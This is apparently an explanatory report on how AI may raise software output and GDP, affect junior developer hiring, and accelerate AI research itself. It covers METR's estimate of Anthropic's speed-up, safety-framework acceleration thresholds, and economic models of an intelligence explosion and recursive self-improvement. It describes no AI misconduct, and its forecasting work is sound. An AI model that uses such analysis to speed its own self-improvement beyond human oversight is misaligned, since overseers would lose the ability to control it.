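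AI could also do much of the work of protecting software, by searching old code for flaws and writing the repairs. The balance will improve only if owners install those repairs as fast as attackers find the flaws, which depends on people and procedures as much as on code.

### The effect on GDP

Hulten's rule, named after the economist Charles Hulten, is a standard way to estimate how much a productivity gain in one sector raises GDP. The estimate is the sector's sales, as a share of GDP, multiplied by its productivity growth. For large changes, economists measure growth with natural logarithms, so a doubling counts as ln 2, or about 0.69. If a sector with sales equal to 3% of GDP doubles its productivity, GDP grows by 0.03 × 0.69, or about 2%.

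Daniotti and colleagues estimate that the US spends $400–600 billion a year on coding, or roughly 1.4–2.1% of its 2024 GDP of about $29 trillion. They combined data on the tasks in almost 900 occupations with average pay, so the estimate includes coding by scientists and analysts as well as by professional developers. Doubling the productivity of that work would add 1.0–1.4% to GDP. The estimate leaves out profits, equipment and the work that surrounds coding, so a share of 3% is not unreasonable. The worldwide share is probably smaller because the US software industry is unusually large.

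Hulten's rule is exact only for small changes, so the gain from a doubling also depends on how easily software can replace other inputs. If it can't replace any, the economy saves half of the 3% of GDP it spent on software, and GDP rises by 1.5%. If software is a good substitute for other inputs (an elasticity of substitution of 2), businesses shift towards it as it gets cheaper, and GDP rises by 3%. In all these cases the gain comes only once. Spread over ten years, a 2% gain adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

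Daniotti and colleagues made a similar calculation for their 2024 data and valued AI-assisted coding in the United States at $9.6–14.4 billion a year. With the larger time savings from randomised trials, the value rises to $64–96 billion, or 0.2–0.3% of GDP. They assumed that extra code is worth as much as existing code. If it is worth less, as the app store data suggest, these figures are too high.

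### Developers' jobs

If software output doubled, companies could need more developers or fewer, depending on whether demand for software grew faster or slower than developers' productivity. The employment data don't show which is happening, but they do show a worse job market for young people in the kinds of work that AI can do.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three.

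Older workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of mass job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Companies mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The gap is not limited to developers, since it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

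Westby and colleagues, cited by Rost and Stephany, found that junior software vacancies declined relative to senior ones after the release of ChatGPT. For the remaining junior vacancies, employers asked for more experience and problem-solving skill. If AI does the simple tasks, beginners may have to start with harder ones, and it is not obvious where they would learn to do them.

Remote work may explain some of this. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so companies prefer people with experience. Jobs that suit remote work are mostly the ones AI can help with, and software developers rank near the top on both. If a study measures only exposure to AI, its estimate of AI's effect could therefore include an effect of remote work.

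Lambert and Schindler tested this with data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. In separate models, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

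The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT existed. AI could still be a reason the decline has continued.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure to check the remote-work explanation in their own data. Before adjustment, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduced that to 15.2 points, so remote work explains little of the gap in the payroll data. However, Lambert and Schindler studied the mix of junior and senior hires, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied the number of young people in work.

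Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell to 9.1 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8.0 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt graduate jobs, or that the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, because jobs that need a degree are often the ones AI can help with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

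Other government data are mixed. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) found in administrative records that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. But Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) found no unusual rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026. Unemployment did not rise significantly even when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

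Both results can be true. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job that AI affects less, and then does not count as unemployed. In the payroll data, growth in the less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in the exposed ones. Fairlie and Wu's data also cover graduates of every kind, so a fall in junior developer hiring could easily be too small to show in the average.

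The managers in Rost and Stephany's survey expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers as well as entry-level workers over the next two years, with a larger drop for entry-level workers. Rost and Stephany had predicted an increase for experienced workers. If the managers are right, output would grow while companies hired fewer developers at both levels, at least in Germany.

### Would anyone notice?

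A world with twice the software output might look much like the present one. People would have better programs at work, with fewer faults, but a hospital with twice as much software would still have the same number of beds and nurses. If SlashData's counts are right, the number of developers in the world has already grown by half in three years. Software output presumably grew a good deal too, though perhaps by less than half because many of the newcomers were beginners, yet most people's daily lives changed little as a result.

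Others expect more change. Daniotti and colleagues say they are optimistic because companies have usually needed years to reorganise around a new general-purpose technology before it raised their productivity. Fairlie and Wu quote business leaders who disagree about jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense".

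Much of this disagreement is about whether software output could double while everything else stays the same. Hulten's rule gives a small number because it assumes that only one small sector improves. An AI system that could do half of a developer's work, including the design and the conversations with customers, could probably also do much of the work of accountants, lawyers and administrators. Doubling software output would then be a minor part of a much larger change. If AI instead doubles software output mainly because code is unusually easy to test automatically, as it was with Bun, other work may gain far less, and an estimate of 1% to 3% of GDP would be about right.

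## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

Anthropic is probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025, and most of the increase probably comes from AI's help with the research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reached this estimate after spending eleven weeks with the company's internal data. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could be 1.3 or 3. No outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google. The companies' own figures for code, agents and staff productivity are often much larger than two, but they measure the work that goes into research rather than the resulting progress.

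### Code and self-reports at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures speed, because engineers might have written some of that code just as quickly themselves.

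The amount of merged code is more informative. At Anthropic, the number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because line counts measure quantity rather than quality. Many but not all of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

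Some of the extra code did jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. As with the port of Bun, the labour saved is a poor measure of the work's value, because Anthropic had never thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time.

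In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams about how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, compared with having no AI at all. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR's developer trials had shown how easily people overestimate such gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it, and argues that Anthropic should say so if it doesn't find the survey very meaningful.

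By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported in informal polls that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

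METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers more widely, and asked how much AI had changed the value of their work rather than its quantity. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects that its staff had its earlier findings in mind. If so, the answers depend partly on what people have read about AI.

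### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

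Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. To reach AL5, an AI system would have to independently find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used Claude to rate work that Claude had helped to do. Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise without those records. The increase from under 1% to 26% is so large that it almost certainly reflects some real change, but a modest error in the ratings could change the 26% figure considerably.

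The share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure the speed-up either. If that work took no human time and everything else took as long as before, output per researcher would rise by a factor of 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. It could also be smaller, because supervision takes time and some of the tasks would never have been worth doing by hand.

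Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If each did as much useful research as a person, the company's research effort would already have grown well over ten-fold, on any reasonable estimate of its staff. It is hard to believe that so large an increase in effort would only double the pace of research.

### OpenAI and Google

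OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set itself a year before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the term as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself judged that it had met the goal. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

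OpenAI's use of agents has grown very quickly. Until June, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, there were 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, or around $150,000 over a working year. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day.

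eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures the work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. An agent might spend eight hours on something a person could do in one, or the reverse. OpenAI's definition of "researcher" is also broad, since it covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain the computing systems.

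The agents still need help with longer tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, leaving out unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in at least once. Stepping in may take only a minute, so this doesn't measure how much time the researchers saved, but it does mean they usually couldn't give an agent half a day's work without supervising it.

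Each researcher also ran more experiments, with a record number in August. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so the agents may not be the cause. Office hours provide better evidence that the agents are useful. Several teams held them to help colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers seem to be taking these problems to agents instead. But high-level planning is still a minimal part of what the agents write.

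Google has published much less. Chan and colleagues quote a statement that Google's staff use AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". OpenAI has made a similar statement about practically all parts of the company. These statements show that use is widespread, but a company could truthfully make them whether AI had raised its pace by 5% or by 500%.

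### What agents can do with little help

Controlled tests show more clearly which parts of research AI can take over. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't imply that real training could run 52 times as fast. The test also doesn't cover choosing the goal or the measure of success, which are given to the model.

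Anthropic has also let agents choose their own experiments in a study of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

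Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5 in 51% of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview in 64%. At 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models could have been useful as a second opinion, but a researcher who always followed them would often have given up a good idea for a worse one.

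Open-ended projects have gone less well when outsiders judged the results. In two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, agents did the engineering for AI research projects, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected the resulting papers. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the models have improved since. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model, fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

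### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress itself. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and records of who contributed what. It also interviewed about 15 staff. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

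The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's score rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement that also allows for problems with the index.

The result was affected by unreleased models, three of which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. The estimate in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, but that did not include all the new data. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, someone could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, though a few points at the end of a trend can change its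 slope a lot.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI is responsible for 80% of a 1.9-fold increase, AI alone contributed a factor of about 1.7.

A change in the models themselves, rather than AI labour, could also explain the acceleration. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, and that the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores jumped when they first appeared, then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, within METR's baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025. Part of the baseline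 therefore reflects an older kind of model that improved more slowly, which would make the later acceleration look bigger than it was.

METR lists other problems with its estimate, two of which could make it too high. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, and AI companies may be improving at those faster than at messier work. The pace between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually low. But 1.9 is an average over a year in which Claude's share of the research was growing, so the rate at the end of the year could have been higher.

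Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

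METR is partly independent of Anthropic. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it free access to their models. METR does not seem to have set out to find this result. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped write the comparison of fast and slow companies, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

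### Eight times the code, twice the progress

An eight-fold rise in code could easily produce less than a two-fold rise in the pace of progress. Coding is only one part of research, and more research does not bring proportionally more progress. Suppose a researcher's output R depends on the amount of useful code, C, and on everything else, N, such as choosing questions and interpreting results:

R = C^a × N^(1 − a)

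The exponent a is the weight of coding in the work. If C rises eight-fold and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^a, which is 2.8 if a is one half and 1.7 if a is one quarter. If all researchers gain equally, research effort rises by the same factor, and the pace of progress rises by that factor raised to the power λ. The table uses one half for both a and λ, only as an example.

| Rise in useful code | Research effort | Pace of AI progress |
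|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

The lower rows matter because eight times as many lines may contain much less than eight times as much useful code.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if new lines of code are as good and as concise as the old ones, the eight-fold rise means that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output under every standard economic model. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. In the formula above, eight times as much useful code more than doubles output whenever a is greater than one third. So the disagreement is partly about how much of research is coding, and partly about whether a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as one in 2024.

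The simple formula also leaves out the time that work spends waiting. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck, and the company now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. A retrospective test suggested that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Anthropic's staff also have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects computing power to limit progress more as other obstacles shrink, since every experiment that an agent proposes needs some to run.

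If AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, as METR estimates, and λ is one half, then AI has raised research effort roughly three-fold, not far from the four-fold median in Anthropic's March poll. With the same λ, the twelve-fold gain that staff reported in October would imply progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is above METR's range. If λ is 1, a 1.7-fold pace takes only a 1.7-fold rise in effort, and both polls are far too high.

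### Acceleration thresholds in the safety frameworks

AI companies have included thresholds for this kind of acceleration in their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. The thresholds use different baselines and factors. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, in one year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a much higher bar for its top level of AI self-improvement. One way to reach that level was to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 described a level at which the use of AI has sped up progress substantially beyond its historical rate.

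METR's estimate is far below OpenAI's five-fold threshold but close to Anthropic's two-fold one, so whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on the details of its definition. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. In its September technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up was at least 1.5-fold but found no sustained two-fold acceleration attributable to AI.

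Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading her colleagues' report that the threshold "has already been crossed". Whether she is right depends partly on whether all of the acceleration counts or only the part due to AI. METR measured a total acceleration of 1.9, which is effectively two-fold, but the part it attributes to AI is nearer 1.7. The answer also depends on the baseline, because METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025 rather than with 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in METR's baseline period than in the older one, the past year's pace was more than 1.9 times the older rate, and possibly more than twice.

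METR (2026) also criticised how Anthropic reaches such conclusions, finding that the evidence in the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that the staff survey behind it was small, that the survey questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it. METR also judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration at the time. In his November statement, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy.

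## Could AI make AI research ten times faster?

AI could probably multiply research effort ten-fold once it can do somewhere between 60% and 90% of the work. Making AI progress ten times as fast would be much harder. If progress grows only with the square root of effort, a ten-fold speedup would take a hundred-fold increase in effort, and AI researchers would also have to learn far more from the same chips. Some researchers at AI companies think AI staff as good as people could achieve that speedup, while others expect progress to become only two or three times as fast. These estimates apply when the AI labour first becomes available, before it has built better AI researchers.

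### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose AI writes and runs every experiment, but people still have to choose them. More AI labour then helps only until people can't choose any faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates the limit. If L is the amount of human research labour and α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, research effort cannot exceed

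L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Each task counts in proportion to the human working time it takes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another.

The ceiling rises with automation partly because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. If AI does 75% of the work, people can put four times as much effort into each remaining task. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), that is the only gain, and research effort can rise at most four-fold. If σ is above 0, AI can also make up for some of the missing human work by doing more of its own. For example, a team that chooses its experiments hastily may still make progress if AI runs many more of them. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling at 75% automation is 35-fold.

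| σ | Share AI must do for 10-fold effort | For 100-fold effort | For 1,000-fold effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.61 | 59% | 83% | 93% |
| 0.83 | 32% | 54% | 69% |

Tadepalli takes the value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of how automation might affect the whole economy, and treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. Because 0.61 was not measured from AI research, the middle row is an example rather than a forecast.

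The ceiling also assumes unlimited inference compute to run the AI workers. In Tadepalli's model, effort can never exceed the combined labour of people and AI, so a ten-fold increase needs AI labour equal to at least nine times that of the human staff. It needs far more if ten-fold is close to the ceiling. With σ at 0.61 and 60% of tasks automated, it would need about 670 times the labour of the human staff. At 75% automation it would need only 12 times, and at 90% the minimum of nine. A small advance in what AI can do could therefore greatly reduce the number of chips needed.

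If all of the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude led in August 2026 counts as automated, automation could multiply research effort there by at most 1.35 if σ is 0, or 2.2 if σ is 0.61.

Tadepalli uses AI's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, to estimate how quickly the share could rise. He assumes that AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it. From the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses for testing, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon would remove about 60% of the remaining human work. His range for the underlying parameter gives figures from 30% to 73%.

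Anthropic's figures suggest a slower rate. Claude had led almost none of the work in February, so the remaining work shrank by about a quarter in six months. Horizons have recently doubled every four to seven months, so they probably doubled about once in that time. The comparison is imperfect because Claude may be able to do work that Anthropic does not yet give it. But a long task in a test suite is likely to be tidier than one in a laboratory, so an AI system that can do the first may fail at the second.

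The remaining human work may also be the hardest to automate. For Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how they spent their time. They described planning and choosing hypotheses as vital but quick, while coding and debugging took much longer, even for senior staff. Owen also showed them sample tasks, such as changing part of a model's design and testing the result, or finding a difficult bug. Their answers suggested that an AI system that could do such tasks might take over half of their working hours.

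At that level, the ceiling would be two-fold if σ is 0 and about six-fold if σ is 0.61, so AI that does only the engineering would probably fall short of ten-fold effort. To reach ten-fold, AI would also have to do a good part of the planning and interpretation, and Cunningham and colleagues mention a "lack of taste" as one reason it might not be able to.

Unreliable AI creates extra human work too. One of Owen's interviewees gave the example of an agent that tries a method from a paper and reports that it failed. The researcher then has to find out whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. The interviews date from 2024, and agents have become much better at this kind of work, but the problem remains whenever nobody knows the right result in advance.

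### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli's ceiling leaves out the chips researchers need to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether research labour can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, compute prices and estimates of each company's compute use.

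Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If a company can easily use one in place of the other, it should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimated the strength of that response, σ, from the equation

ln(K / H) = constant + σ ln(w / r)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is pay and r is the price of compute. This σ applies to chips and people, whereas Tadepalli's applies to different research tasks.

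The estimate was 2.58, meaning that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. Any value above 1 means that researchers and chips are good substitutes, so enough AI labour could overcome a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version that counts experiments instead of chips. Researchers may learn little about a large model by testing one a thousand times smaller, so companies may need bigger experiments as their models grow. Whitfill and Wu divided each company's research compute by the compute it used for training to get the number of near-full-scale experiments it could run. The price of such an experiment rose faster than pay. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra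 experiments.

The two answers have very different consequences for a company with a fixed supply of chips. If σ is below 1, even unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most

γ^(−σ/(1 − σ))

where γ (gamma) is the weight of compute in research at the start. If people and chips begin with equal weight, γ is 0.5. The ceiling is then two-fold with σ at 0.5, and it reaches ten-fold only when σ is about 0.77. With σ at 2.58 there is no ceiling, and about 25 times the labour gives ten times the effort.

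The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant. When the equation behind that estimate holds training compute fixed, research compute is fixed too, so the estimate depends only on changes in staff numbers.

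The first estimate is also fragile, since it dropped to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way. A value just below 1 would put a very high ceiling on effort. The staff numbers also include people who do no research. Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on compute is mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with training runs.

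### Learning more from the same chips

Even if Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, AI could get round the shortage by making small experiments more informative. Their full measure of experiments is

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x allows for learning from smaller tests. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth the size of the full training run, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu keep x constant, which amounts to assuming that AI researchers are no better than people at predicting large results from small ones. If AI could learn as much from experiments a tenth of the size, the same chips would support ten times as many.

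Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each of their colleagues and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, giving 900 times the research labour. The companies' usual supply of chips would keep growing at its recent rate, and they would have enough extra chips to run the copies.

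The researchers disagreed about how much small experiments would help. Two thought that using them wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 20% or less, while another expected that part to go ten times as fast. One said small experiments might have missed the value of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. This method works on GPT-3 and GPT-4, but it might not improve much smaller predecessors such as GPT-2. If so, a thousand experiments on GPT-2 would have led researchers to drop it.

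Some ideas do carry over to larger models. In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one participant pointed out that developers still use techniques that researchers found with far less compute, including the transformer, the basic design of today's language models. Another noted that many published ideas look promising in small tests but then don't help large models, or even harm them. How much AI could improve x probably depends on whether it can learn to tell which ideas will carry over.

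Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that by the time AI can do all AI research, a company might train a model roughly as good as GPT-4 in a week on 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But developers also use better algorithms in their largest models. If they keep making those models bigger and every test has to grow with them, the number of tests they can run doesn't rise.

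A company could avoid this by working on smaller models. A participant in the same discussion estimated that using a thousandth of the training compute would set a company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If research on smaller models went ten times as fast, the company would catch up in about five months. That would be worthwhile unless the methods that matter most only work on large models.

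Choosing better experiments might also help. One of Forethought's interviewees thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI might gain a lot by picking more of the best ones. Another believed competent researchers already choose almost as well as anyone could, because noisy results limit how much they can learn from past experiments. Estimates of the gain ranged from 10% to five-fold for better experiment design, and from 5% to five-fold for eliminating bugs. Some interviewees counted a flawless experiment that answers the wrong question as a bug, which makes the higher estimates for bugs easier to understand.

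### Long training runs and scarce data

At ten times the present pace, a year's progress would take just over five weeks, but a large training run can take three months. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again. Companies could also use more efficient methods to reach the same capability with less training, they suggest, but they say nobody knows how far either approach can go.

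Shorter training runs may set a company back only modestly. A company that stops a three-month run after five weeks uses about 40% of the compute, so it needs algorithms 2.5 times as efficient to reach the same capability. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as it has recently, that improvement takes about six months. The company loses those six months only once, and at ten times the pace it makes up for them in less than three weeks. But the benefits of some methods may appear only late in a long run, so researchers would not see them.

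Data could be a harder limit, at least in some fields. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers have partly solved this in mathematics and coding by letting a model make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. This approach suits AI research because an agent can change training code and measure the result. It is less suited to biology, where laboratory experiments are slow and the results are often noisy.

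Better algorithms may also reduce the need for data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has come from getting more out of the same data, in which case a shortage of data would not hold back progress. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that a company could produce data by having large groups of AI workers work on a problem, then training the next model to imitate the whole group. Another thought robotics would still have to wait for data from the physical world. So progress could be ten times as fast in coding but much slower in robotics.

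### Slower companies and faster ones

Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the gain from more, better and faster researchers without measuring any of these limits. They compare SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, and infer the gain from how much a company would lose with fewer, weaker and slower researchers. Their best guess is a gain of about twenty-fold.

The argument depends on whether adding labour helps research as much as removing it hurts. The table shows how research output changes when labour rises or falls twenty-fold and the chips stay the same. It uses the same kind of model as Whitfill and Wu, with people and chips equally important at the start.

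| σ between people and chips | With a twentieth of the labour | With 20 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Output falls to a tenth | Output rises 1.9-fold |
| 1 | Output falls to about a fifth | Output rises 4.5-fold |
| 2 | Output falls to about a third | Output rises 7.5-fold |

The effects are equal only when σ is 1. If people and chips are poor substitutes, having too few researchers hurts a company badly, but having extra researchers helps little. So one can believe both that SlowCorp would fail and that AutomatedCorp would barely beat NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland recognise this problem and compare it to growing wheat with land and water, where a farm with a hundredth of the water grows much less wheat but one with a hundred times the water grows hardly any more.

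They give two reasons to think AI research is different. The compute used in it grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years to 2025, yet researchers remained useful, so it would be a strange coincidence if more labour stopped helping just now. They also imagine aliens who have the same chips as people but think fifty times more slowly. Human researchers would look to these aliens much as AutomatedCorp's AI staff look to us. If we cannot tell where humans fall on this scale, we should expect the step from humans to AI staff to help about as much as the step from aliens to humans.

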